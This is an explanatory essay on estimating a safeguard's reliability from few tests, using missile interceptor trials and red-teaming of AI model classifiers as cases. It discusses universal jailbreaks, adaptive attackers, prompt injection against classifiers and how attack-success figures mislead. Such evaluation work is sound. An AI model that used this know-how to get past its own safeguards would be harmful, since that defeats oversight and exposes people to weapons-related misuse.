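# Estimating a safeguard's reliability from few tests when attackers adapt

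## What is being estimated, and why tests are few

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a harmful outcome, such as a missile interceptor or a filter on an AI model's answers. Its reliability is the probability that it stops an attack drawn from a specified set under specified conditions. Engineers estimate this probability from trials, which are independent tests recorded as successes or failures. For some safeguards, full trials are so expensive or slow that engineers have only a few, so they supplement them with prior knowledge and simulation. The resulting estimate applies to future attacks that resemble the tested ones, but an attacker who studies the safeguard or learns from failed attempts has good reason to try a different attack.

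### Two safeguards and their trials

The older case is the Ground-Based Interceptor, a rocket that the United States keeps ready against long-range missiles. It carries a kill vehicle, which steers using data from ground radars and its own sensors and destroys the target by colliding with it outside the atmosphere. Each flight test cost about $250 million, and there was usually one a year, according to Buontempo's 2013 paper *Assessing System Reliability with Limited Flight Testing*. He wrote it for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that works for the US Department of Defense.

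In this case, a trial is a flight in which the system tries to intercept a target. GAO's *Missile Defense*, a 2022 audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office, separates intercept tests, in which the system engages one or more targets that represent a threat, from non-intercept tests, which check some aspect of performance and may involve no target. Only an intercept test can end in a destroyed target, and even then analysts have to study the data to establish what damage the impact did. A miss counts as a failure, and so does a booster that breaks up in flight if the estimate covers the whole interceptor. An engineer estimating the reliability of the kill vehicle alone would leave out the flight with the broken booster.

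The number of trials in a salvo test depends on what is being estimated. *Missile Defense in Trouble?*, in The National Interest, describes a March 2019 test in which the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, fired two interceptors. That test is one trial of whether a pair of interceptors stops a missile, and at most two trials of a single interceptor's reliability. Those two are hardly independent, since both interceptors flew on the same day and relied on the same sensors.

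The newer case is an AI model that a company wants to release. The company adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful, and pays experts to spend some weeks trying to get past them. This is red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and try to make a safeguard fail. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) traces the term to military war games, by way of cybersecurity. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such an exercise on a prototype at the AI company Anthropic. It had 405 invited participants, rewards of up to $15,000 and ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants were looking for a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to give help its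 safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of requests.

Sharma and colleagues' main test for a failure of the filter was whether an attack could get all ten questions answered with at least half as much detail as the model gave without safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the half-detail threshold for the next generation of classifiers but used eight questions, and classed an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got more than five of them answered. An attack that gets six questions answered is therefore a high-risk vulnerability but not a complete break.

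Even with a clear threshold, some cases remain open to dispute. One report in the 2025 exercise looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the deployment software, which kept releasing up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) after the classifier had flagged the output. The safeguard as a whole had therefore failed even though the classifier worked. In June 2026 a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Requests about cybersecurity are especially hard to classify because, as Anthropic notes in its jailbreak framework for Fable 5, the same break-in technique can be harmful or a normal part of a security professional's job, depending on who uses it and under what authorisation. If testers settle the definition only after seeing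 the results, they can change whether an attempt counts as a success.

The unit of a trial also needs to be defined carefully. It may be a single prompt or a campaign, which is a sequence of attempts by one attacker, each informed by the last. Suppose that one prompt in a thousand gets through and that prompts succeed or fail independently. Reliability per prompt is then 99.9%. An attacker who sends a thousand prompts gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, so reliability per campaign is about 37%. A real campaign can go worse for the defender than this calculation suggests, because attackers use what they learn from earlier prompts to write later ones.

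### Why full trials are scarce

Money is the obvious limit on interceptor tests. GAO found that the Missile Defense Agency requested an average of $1.3 billion a year for flight tests across all its systems, and that the cost estimates behind the request were inaccurate. After a design problem turned up in a new version of the interceptor, the cost of the flight tests to confirm its capability rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, according to a GAO finding quoted in Defense Daily. Schedules also slip. IDA's *Assessing Missile Defense Flight Test Plans* (2023) reports that 37% of flight tests between 2009 and 2019 took place as planned. The 2019 salvo test was repeatedly postponed over 13 years. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists range safety, security and logistics alongside cost as limits on live testing.

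A prompt, by contrast, costs almost nothing. For *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), researchers used software to generate hundreds of thousands of attack attempts. AI developers lack full trials, in which a capable person works on the safeguard for as long as a determined attacker would. Sharma and colleagues estimate that their exercise took 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The central estimate averages less than twelve hours for each of the 405 people they invited. Few people can both jailbreak a model and judge whether its chemistry is right, and a release date limits how long they can work.

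Danger limits both kinds of test. Testers fire interceptors at target vehicles rather than live nuclear warheads, and they score a model's weapon instructions with a grading scheme rather than letting a red-teamer follow them to the end. Even a "full" trial therefore only approximates the event that the safeguard exists to prevent.

### Reliable against which attacks?

IDA treats the reliability of military equipment as the likelihood that a system will complete a mission. A safeguard's mission depends on what the attacker sends, so a reliability figure has a definite meaning only for a specified set of attacks.

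DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2025, states that the system defending the US homeland has demonstrated a capability against a small number of ballistic missiles with ranges above 3,000 kilometres and simple countermeasures, such as decoys, when the full network of sensors supports it. That statement does not cover a large salvo or a missile with sophisticated decoys. More hits under the same narrow conditions would not extend it to those cases. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) criticises ten early intercept tests for such narrow conditions, since all of them used prototype or surrogate parts instead of production interceptors and launched the interceptor from the same atoll.

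AI safeguards are at least as uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow class of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. Developers put most of their protective work into a few kinds of request, so "the reliability of the model" could mean either figure. When OpenAI published a refusal rate for its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, it correctly tied the number to its own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, but an outsider who cannot inspect the set learns little about how the model performs outside it.

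Once the set of attacks is fixed, there are two quantities to estimate, average reliability and worst-case reliability. Let s(a) be the probability that the safeguard stops an attack of type a, and w(a) the share of future attacks that will be of that type. Average reliability is the sum of w(a) × s(a) over all types. Worst-case reliability is the smallest s(a) in the set. Suppose there are a hundred equally common types of attack, and the safeguard always stops ninety-nine of them and never stops the last. Its average reliability is 99% and its worst-case reliability is zero. If attackers find out which type works, they all switch to it, so w(a) for that type rises to 1 and average reliability falls to zero, even though the safeguard hasn't changed.

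Which quantity matters depends on who is attacking and how much harm one success does. When a filter faces many careless users who copy known tricks and can each do only a little damage, the average is a fair guide to the total damage. For universal jailbreaks, the relevant quantity is nearer the worst case, because a single one gives its finder, and anyone the finder tells, a model that behaves as if it had no safeguards. Testers cannot measure the literal worst case over every possible input. They can only report the best attack they found, and a better one may exist. Their result therefore gives an upper bound on worst-case reliability but no lower bound, consistent with CSET's warning that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

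In practice, researchers settle for measuring the best attack that people with a given level of skill find with a given amount of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use two measures. One is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries, which averages over everything the red-teamers sent, including queries that led nowhere. The other is the shortest time anyone took to find such a vulnerability, which depends only on the fastest red-teamer and so is closer to a worst case for a given group of testers.

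The attack success rate, the most common figure in work on AI safeguards, involves a similar choice, because it can be the share of attempts or the share of targets on which an attack defeats the safeguard. If an attacker tries ten prompts on each forbidden request and exactly one of the ten works each time, the success rate is 10% by attempts and 100% by targets. Pooling several methods of attack dilutes the figure further. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* covers four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and warns in its abstract that aggregate figures make the remaining weakness look smaller than it is.

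### Who changes what

A fixed attack is an attack, or a distribution of attacks, that does not change in response to test results. The simplest statistics assume a fixed attack, a fixed safeguard and a fixed test plan. Any of the three can change, and writers often call all such changes "adaptation", although they affect the estimate differently.

The tester may change the tests. OpenAI used both fixed and changing tests for GPT-6 Astra. Its safety overview describes regression tests, which replay jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and new rounds of red-teaming with its latest automated attackers. Missile testers also choose what to test. According to DOT&E, the Missile Defense Agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate a specific new capability, which makes the test less operationally realistic. If a tester picks each trial after seeing the last one, the trials are no longer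 a simple random sample, and a plain count of successes may mislead even if outside attackers never change.

An adaptive attacker chooses each attempt based on earlier results or the safeguard's design, so an accurate test record can still describe attacks that nobody will use again. DOT&E has noted since fiscal 2021 that adversaries develop new missile threats faster than the United States develops test targets and threat models to match. Missile threats change over years, whereas someone attacking an AI model can revise a prompt within minutes of a refusal. Adaptive red-teaming imitates such an attacker, and how well it does so depends on the red team's skill, time and knowledge of the safeguard.

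Finally, the defender may change the safeguard, so that earlier trials measured something that no longer exists in the same form. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* gives two examples from work with American and British government testers. The testers got past early classifiers by prompt injection (instructions planted in material an AI system reads, to turn it against its user's wishes), and Anthropic patched the weakness. They also found a universal jailbreak that led the company to restructure the safeguard instead of patching the single flaw. Some changes make safeguards less strict. In September 2026, Anthropic adjusted the safeguards for Fable 5.1 to block fewer harmless requests than those of Fable 5 had at launch. Interceptors change too, and DOT&E wants proper operational tests of the updates that the Missile Defense Agency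 makes to THAAD, a shorter-range system, in response to real-world events.

If a company's jailbreak tests go better in September than in June, the classifier may have improved, the testers may have sent easier attacks, or the company may have fixed only the weaknesses that its regression tests check. All three can happen to the same safeguard in the same month, and the company cannot tell from the two scores alone which did.

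### From test results to a claim about future attacks

Inferring a safeguard's reliability from a handful of trials takes several steps, each of which rests on an assumption. The first step is to compute a confidence bound from the number of successes and the number of trials. A confidence bound is a limit on the probability of success, calculated by a method that is wrong no more often than a stated rate, such as 5%. The usual calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the probability of success is the same in each.

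With few trials the bound is loose, so the next step is to add prior knowledge. For the interceptor, Buontempo proposes starting with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown reliability before the test results are taken into account. The analyst then updates the prior with those results to get the posterior, the revised distribution. This method was developed partly because full tests of nuclear power plants and nuclear weapons were similarly scarce. The prior can draw on bench tests, ground tests and data on single components, provided that a component behaves in flight as it did on the bench.

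Simulation extends the evidence to conditions that nobody has fully tested, such as a larger salvo. Analysts have to validate a simulation by checking its predictions against real tests, which shows where they can trust it. Validation requires flights or campaigns, which are scarce, and DOT&E still sees significant gaps in the independent accreditation of the missile defence models.

The last step is to infer how well the safeguard will stop future attacks from its estimated probability of stopping attacks of the tested kind. To do this, the analyst has to assume that future attackers will draw from the same set of attacks as the testers did, in roughly the same proportions. More trials of the same kind tighten the bound and sharpen the posterior, but they provide no evidence for that assumption, because it concerns what attackers outside the test programme will decide to do.

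## What a few tests show if the attack does not change

If the attack is fixed, the trials are independent, and the safeguard fails each one with the same probability p, then its reliability is 1 − p and it stops n attacks in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A safeguard that fails one time in ten therefore has about a 35% chance of passing all ten trials in a ten-trial test. The Union of Concerned Scientists uses the same model for interceptor tests, comparing a hit or a miss to the two sides of a coin.

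### What a clean record rules out

An engineer can turn this probability into a confidence bound by finding the lowest reliability at which a clean record would still have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for the reliability, 1 − p, gives a 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/n). For ten successes in ten trials, the bound is 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.74, so the safeguard may still let through about a quarter of attacks.

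The 5% is the method's error rate, so it does not follow that this particular safeguard has a 95% chance of being better than 0.74. That conclusion requires a prior.

By the same equation, showing a reliability of R takes ln 0.05 / ln R clean trials, rounded up. That is 59 trials for 95% reliability and 299 for 99%. At Buontempo's figures of $250 million a flight and one flight a year, 59 interceptor tests would cost almost $15 billion and take 59 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists likewise says that dozens of tests are needed for confidence in the system's reliability.

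When a long series of n tests produces no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This shortcut, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, taking it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Surgeons had published series of keyhole operations in which no patient lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Under the rule, the upper bound on that risk was 4 in 1,000 for the largest series and 12 in 100 for the smallest. The rule always errs on the cautious side, and the error is larger when n is small. It gives 15% instead of the exact 14% at n = 20, and 30% instead of 26% at n = 10.

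The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, which is easy to mistake for an estimate. Drug regulators have companies apply the rule to side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make an unseen side effect look more frequent than it is. Likewise, a few tests without a failure leave the upper limit high because they provide little information, and the safeguard may still be excellent.

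The meaning of zero observed failures also depends on how hard someone looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask about this first when a report gives zero events. If a grader recognises only 60% of a model's harmful answers, the visible failure rate is 0.6p, so the upper bound on the true rate p is 3/n divided by 0.6. After 300 prompts with no visible failures, that bound is 1.7% instead of 1%.

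### Records that contain failures

Most introductory textbooks calculate an interval for the success rate by taking the observed share of successes, p̂, and adding and subtracting 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). With nine successes in ten tests, the interval runs from 0.71 to 1.09, which extends above 100%. With ten in ten, the margin is zero, so the formula implies that the safeguard is certainly perfect.

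A larger sample does not reliably make the textbook 95% confidence interval contain the true rate 95% of the time. When the true rate is 0.005, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but 79.2% of the time with 592, according to *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001). The interval is least reliable when the true rate is close to 0 or 1, and a good safeguard has a failure rate close to 0.

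The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its lower bound is the reliability at which a record at least as good as the observed one would occur 5% of the time. For nine successes in ten trials, that means nine or ten successes, so the engineer solves R^10 + 10 × R^9 × (1 − R) = 0.05 and gets 0.61, down from 0.74 with no failures. The table gives the exact 95% lower bound on reliability for other numbers of trials.

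| Trials | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 299 | 0.990 | 0.984 |

If one trial fails, demonstrating 95% reliability takes 93 trials in total instead of 59, and demonstrating 99% takes 473 instead of 299. These totals hold only if the tester fixes the number of trials in advance rather than continuing until the results look good enough.

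These bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is the risk of overrating the safeguard. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side, so its lower end is 0.69 for ten successes in ten tests. Published figures for the same test results can differ for this reason alone.

Statisticians disagree about whether the exact method's guarantee justifies its wider intervals. The method errs at most 5% of the time, whatever the true reliability. Because successes are counted in whole numbers, it usually errs less often than that and gives a wider interval than necessary. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra width and the extra trials required. For 40 trials or fewer, Brown and colleagues prefer two narrower intervals, one of them due to Wilson (1927). After ten successes in ten trials, the one-sided version of Wilson's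 method gives a lower bound of 0.79. But a safeguard with a true reliability just under 0.79 has a 9% chance of passing all ten trials, so the method would overrate it nearly twice as often as the stated 5%. The exact bound is the better choice when overrating a safeguard is the dangerous mistake.

Real interceptor records give wide intervals by either method. In *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, Grego (2014) expected the Missile Defense Agency to report nine successes in 17 tests of the system that includes the Ground-Based Interceptor. The exact two-sided interval for that record runs from 28% to 77%, so the record is compatible with a system that misses most of the time and with one that hits three times in four.

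### Trials that share a cause

Seventeen flights count as 17 trials only if they are independent. Interceptors from the same production batch may all have the same flaw, and prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction is to divide the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each related group and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are (0 if they are no more alike than outcomes from different groups, 1 if they are always the same). The result is the effective sample size, roughly the number of independent trials that would provide the same information.

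Suppose ten interceptors, from two batches of five, all fly without failure. If a flaw always affects a whole batch, ρ is 1, the design effect is 5, and the ten flights count as two trials. The lower bound on reliability then drops from 0.74 to 0.05^(1/2), or 0.22. In practice ρ is usually lower, but ten flights are too few to estimate it well.

In tests of AI models, weak correlation within large groups has a similar effect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that groups of 25 prompts with a ρ of only 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 500 such prompts have an effective size of 147. Kaur adds that the effective size is only an approximation and recommends a model in which the failure rate varies from group to group. If the average failure rate is 1%, the chance of a clean record over those 500 prompts is 0.7% if they are treated as independent,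 23% with the effective size of 147, and about 8% in a standard version of the recommended model (the beta-binomial). Using the effective size overcorrects in this case, but ignoring the groups understates the chance of a misleading clean record more than tenfold.

Kaur uses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 as an example of a result whose unit is unclear. Anthropic tried 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and counted four prompts on which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. The exact 95% interval for the failure rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive responses, however, and nobody outside Anthropic can work out the failure rate per response, because the card reports how many prompts produced a bad response but not how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. Readers also cannot treat the responses as 1,640 independent trials, because five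 responses to the same prompt are bound to resemble each other.

### How far a clean record should move belief

A confidence bound shows which failure rates a record rules out. Kaur also asks how much the record should change the mind of someone who is choosing between two hypotheses. Under the first, the risk is elevated, and the model gives harmful answers to a share p of the test prompts. Under the second, the risk is acceptable and the share is rp, where r is a fraction that Kaur usually sets at one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

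Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

The posterior odds of elevated risk are the prior odds multiplied by Λ. If Λ is 1, the record is no evidence either way. The further Λ falls below 1, the more strongly the record favours acceptable risk.

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful prompts, contains 520 prompts. If the two possible harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run on AdvBench has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, which lowers the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. At these lower rates, a clean run is likely under both hypotheses, so it is only weak evidence against elevated risk.

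Kaur calls the chance that a model with harm rate p produces no harmful answers in n prompts the false-certification probability. It is (1 − p)^n again, here as a percentage:

| Harm rate p | n = 250 | n = 520 | n = 2,100 | n = 5,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9 | 59.4 | 12.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 81.1 | 60.7 | 36.8 | 0.0 |
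| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 97.9 | 95.1 | 90.5 | 36.8 |

The eight test sets that Kaur reviews have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. All but the smallest have at least a 95% chance of exposing a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none has that high a chance of exposing a rate of 1 in 1,000. The 59.4% "false certification" figure in the second row is the chance that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 passes. The name makes it easy to misread as the chance that a model which has passed is unsafe, which also depends on how common unsafe models are.

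The next table gives the number of clean prompts that each standard of evidence requires, with r at one half.

| Standard | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

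When the harm rate is ten times lower, a tester needs about ten times as many prompts to meet the same standard. Every tester has a limited budget, so below some harm rate no clean run within that budget can meet the standard. Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift the odds within a fixed budget. With 100,000 independent prompts, a clean run can halve the odds of elevated risk only if the harm rate in question is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Reanalysing the same scores cannot raise the ceiling, but a more sensitive grader can help because it counts borderline answers as harmful, which makes the event under study less rare.

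The row of the table a developer needs depends on the loss from a wrong decision. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one. Release then has the lower expected loss if the posterior odds of elevated risk are at most 1/L, which requires a likelihood ratio of at most 1/(L × prior odds). If an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, the threshold is 0.01, and for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 the developer needs 9,204 clean prompts. With prior odds of one to nine, the threshold rises to 0.09 and 4,813 prompts are enough. Two developers with the same test record and the same L can therefore reach opposite decisions if their priors differ.

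The figures in both tables are correct and can be checked with a calculator, but they are less new than the paper's title suggests. Kaur, the sole author, acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the central bound dates from 1983. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs and published the paper as a preprint. The harm rates in the tables are assumptions. Kaur describes the real rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as contested and largely unmeasured, so the tables show what a test could establish at a given harm rate, but not which rate applies to a real danger.

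The value of r is another assumption, and it strongly affects how many prompts are needed. Setting r at one half means that a model with half the unacceptable harm rate counts as acceptable, and two rates that close are hard to tell apart. With an unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000, cutting the odds by a factor of ten takes 4,602 prompts. It would take about 23,000 if the acceptable rate were only 10% below the unacceptable one, and about 2,560 if it were 90% below.

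Kaur's abstract states that, above a certain harm rate, a clean record outweighs a single reproduced failure. This needs a correction, because the two results can both favour the lower harm rate, which Kaur's own derivation implies but the abstract omits. For 520 prompts and harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean record does carry about 1.4 times as much evidence as a record with one failure (measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio). But those rates predict about five failures and about three, so a record with just one failure also favours the lower rate. With 520 prompts, a clean record outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. If the question is whether a model can produce any dangerous answer at all, one reproduced failure shows that it can, however many other prompts come back clean.

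Kaur extends the formula from fixed prompts to any test procedure, counting a whole campaign as one trial. Let q₁ be the probability that the procedure breaks a model with elevated risk, and q₀ the probability that it breaks an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of n clean runs, in which the procedure fails to break the model, is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n. With illustrative values of q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one clean run cuts the odds of elevated risk by a factor of nine. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, five clean runs cut the odds by a factor of less than eight, because the procedure breaks most models of either kind and a clean run is mostly luck. Developers can measure q₁ by running the procedure on a model they know to be vulnerable, but q₀ is harder to estimate. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such vulnerable reference models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds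 on them.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

Developers often want to show that a new safeguard is better than an old one, which takes more data than bounding the harm rate of a single safeguard. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance of detecting that fall is 23%.

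Testing more prompts does not help if the two rates measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by Microsoft researchers, sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. Two-year survival on one drug and three-year survival on another, for example, are not. Measurement validity requires that each reported rate be a good measurement of its quantity.

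Their main example of incoherence is a published claim that one jailbreaking method beat another on the same model by 89% to 31%. The winning method had 392 responses to each harmful request, while the losing method had one. The researchers counted a success for the winning method if the best of its responses was harmful. A method that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of working at least once in 392 independent attempts, so we can't tell from the published figures which method is stronger.

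Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone achieves. They gave an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 160 requests without a jailbreak and sampled 50 responses to each. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaking methods on the same model, the best method scored 88% and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

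Poorly chosen requests can distort a measurement. In the earlier study, ten requests were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. A high attack success rate on such a list is weak evidence about safety. Comparisons between topics have a related problem, because nobody has matched the requests about crime, for example, with those about adult content for difficulty.

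Grading errors can make equally safe systems appear to differ. If α is the true attack success rate, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems with a true rate of 50% and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the grader has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, which gives 60%. They also cite a published case in which the choice of grader reversed a ranking. A rule-based grader put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an AI grader put it at 64% and 36% respectively.

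The same formula shows why grading is hardest for good safeguards. If the true success rate is 1 in 1,000 and the grader wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and about 10 of every 11 recorded successes are mistakes. People have to check the flagged answers by hand before computing a bound.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

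These calculations require p to be constant, as well as independent trials or an estimated correction for dependence. When p varies, a clean record still bounds the average failure rate across the trials, but it supports a claim about any one kind of trial much less strongly. For example, ten clean flights, five against an easy target and five against a hard one, give a lower bound of 74% on average reliability. The bound for the hard target alone is 55%, because only five flights tested it.

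Interceptor records mix trials in this way. The nine successes in 17 tests include prototypes and two versions of the kill vehicle, as Grego notes, so the interval from 28% to 77% does not describe any one interceptor that could be launched. The Department of Defense's broader count was 65 hits in 81 attempts, or 80%. That total includes interceptors such as Patriot, which is for short-range missiles, so it is of little use for judging a defence against long-range ones. Separating the versions would make each record easier to interpret but widen its interval.

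Finally, the tests have to represent the attacks that the model receives in use. Kaur points out that a kind of prompt on which the model always fails could be almost absent from the test distribution but make up nearly all of the prompts in use. The model could then pass every test and still have a failure rate close to 100% in use.

The gap between the two distributions can be partly measured. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public test set with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries come from ordinary users, though, and a test set of attacks should look different from ordinary use. The test prompts would need to be compared with those of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

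## Adding prior knowledge and simulation to a few tests

Five flights without a failure give a lower bound of 0.55 on an interceptor's reliability, but its engineers also have evidence from motor firings on test stands, vibration tests of its electronics and many simulated intercepts. Bayesian methods express such knowledge as a prior and combine it with the flight results, and simulation extends the results to conditions that nobody has flown. Both can make an estimate much more precise, but they add assumptions that engineers can barely check with a few flights.

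### From prior to posterior

The usual prior for a reliability R is the beta distribution, which Buontempo also chose for the interceptor. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and its density at R is proportional to

R^(a − 1) × (1 − R)^(b − 1)

The mean of a Beta(a, b) prior is a / (a + b). Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior, makes every reliability between 0 and 1 equally likely. Beta(18, 2) has a mean of 0.9 and puts about 92% of its probability above 0.8.

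If the trials are independent and share the same R, the number of successes has a binomial distribution, and the probability of s successes and f failures is proportional to R^s × (1 − R)^f. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density is proportional to the prior density times that probability. The exponents add, so the posterior is another beta distribution, Beta(a + s, b + f). Because successes are added to a and failures to b, the prior carries about as much weight as a + b earlier trials.

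The table shows how five clean tests change two priors. The 5% point is the reliability that the safeguard exceeds with 95% probability, given the prior.

| Prior | 5% point before | 5% point after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Beta(18, 2) | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

With Beta(18, 2) the engineer can claim 0.82 instead of 0.61, but the prior alone gave 0.77. The five tests, which would cost $1.25 billion at Buontempo's price, raised the figure by 0.05. A reader who sees only 0.82 will credit the tests with confidence that came from the prior, so an honest report also gives the figure from before the tests.

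A strong, optimistic prior can also keep the estimate high after poor test results. Suppose an engineer had started with Beta(18, 2) and then seen nine successes in 17 tests, the record that Grego expected the Missile Defense Agency to report in 2014. The posterior would be Beta(27, 10), with a mean of 73%, although the interceptors hit in only 53% of the tests. With the uniform prior, the mean would be 53%.

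A favourable prior can make a very high reliability harder to show. Under Beta(18, 2), a failure rate of around 10% is likely, so it takes many clean tests to bring the estimated rate well below that. Beyond about 30 clean tests, the uniform prior gives the higher 5% point. The 5% point reaches 0.95 after 58 clean tests with the uniform prior and 74 with Beta(18, 2).

The same arithmetic limits what we can predict from a clean record. Under the uniform prior, after n clean trials the probability that the next n are also clean is (n + 1) / (2n + 1). That is 55% for five trials and close to 50% for a long series. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about software in 1993. In the same year, Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates required of life-critical software. Showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes on the order of a billion hours of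 testing, or about 114,000 years for a single copy. Nearly all of the support for a claim of such a rate comes from the prior.

### A system prior built from component reliabilities

Buontempo proposes splitting the interceptor into components and giving each one its own beta prior. If every component has to work and they fail independently, the interceptor's reliability is the product of the component reliabilities. When new data arrive, the analyst updates the component priors and recalculates the product.

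Giving each component a uniform prior implies a pessimistic prior for the whole system. With five components, the system's mean reliability is (1/2)^5, or about 3%, so an engineer who claims to know nothing about the components has in effect predicted that the interceptor will almost never work. Buontempo therefore makes the starting parameters depend on the number of components. For five components, a system prior with the mean and variance of a uniform distribution requires roughly Beta(1.3, 0.2) for each component, with a mean of 0.87.

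Component tests can then support a strong claim. If each of an interceptor's five components has a uniform prior and passes 50 bench tests, each component's posterior is Beta(51, 1). Multiplying the five reliabilities gives a posterior for the interceptor whose 5% point is 0.84 before any flight test. Five successful flights, each exercising all five components, raise it only to 0.85. The flights add little here because the calculation treats a bench test of a component as equal to a flight test of it and assumes that every fault lies inside a single component. It leaves out faults such as a part working alone but failing when its neighbour vibrates.

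The agency once made a similar argument in public. General Kadish, who then headed it, testified that interceptors succeeded 88% of the time once they reached the "endgame", the final approach to the target, and that many test failures came from quality control problems that kept the interceptor from getting that far. In *An Assessment of the MDA's 'Endgame Success' Argument*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that he undercounted the endgame failures and pooled systems that work quite differently. Even a correct endgame figure is only one of the probabilities that must be multiplied to get the reliability of the whole system. The group reports that in the ten prototype tests of the long-range system, two interceptors failed to launch and two kill vehicles failed to separate from their boosters. Five of the other six hit, so the success rate was 83% in the endgame but 50% for the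 system.

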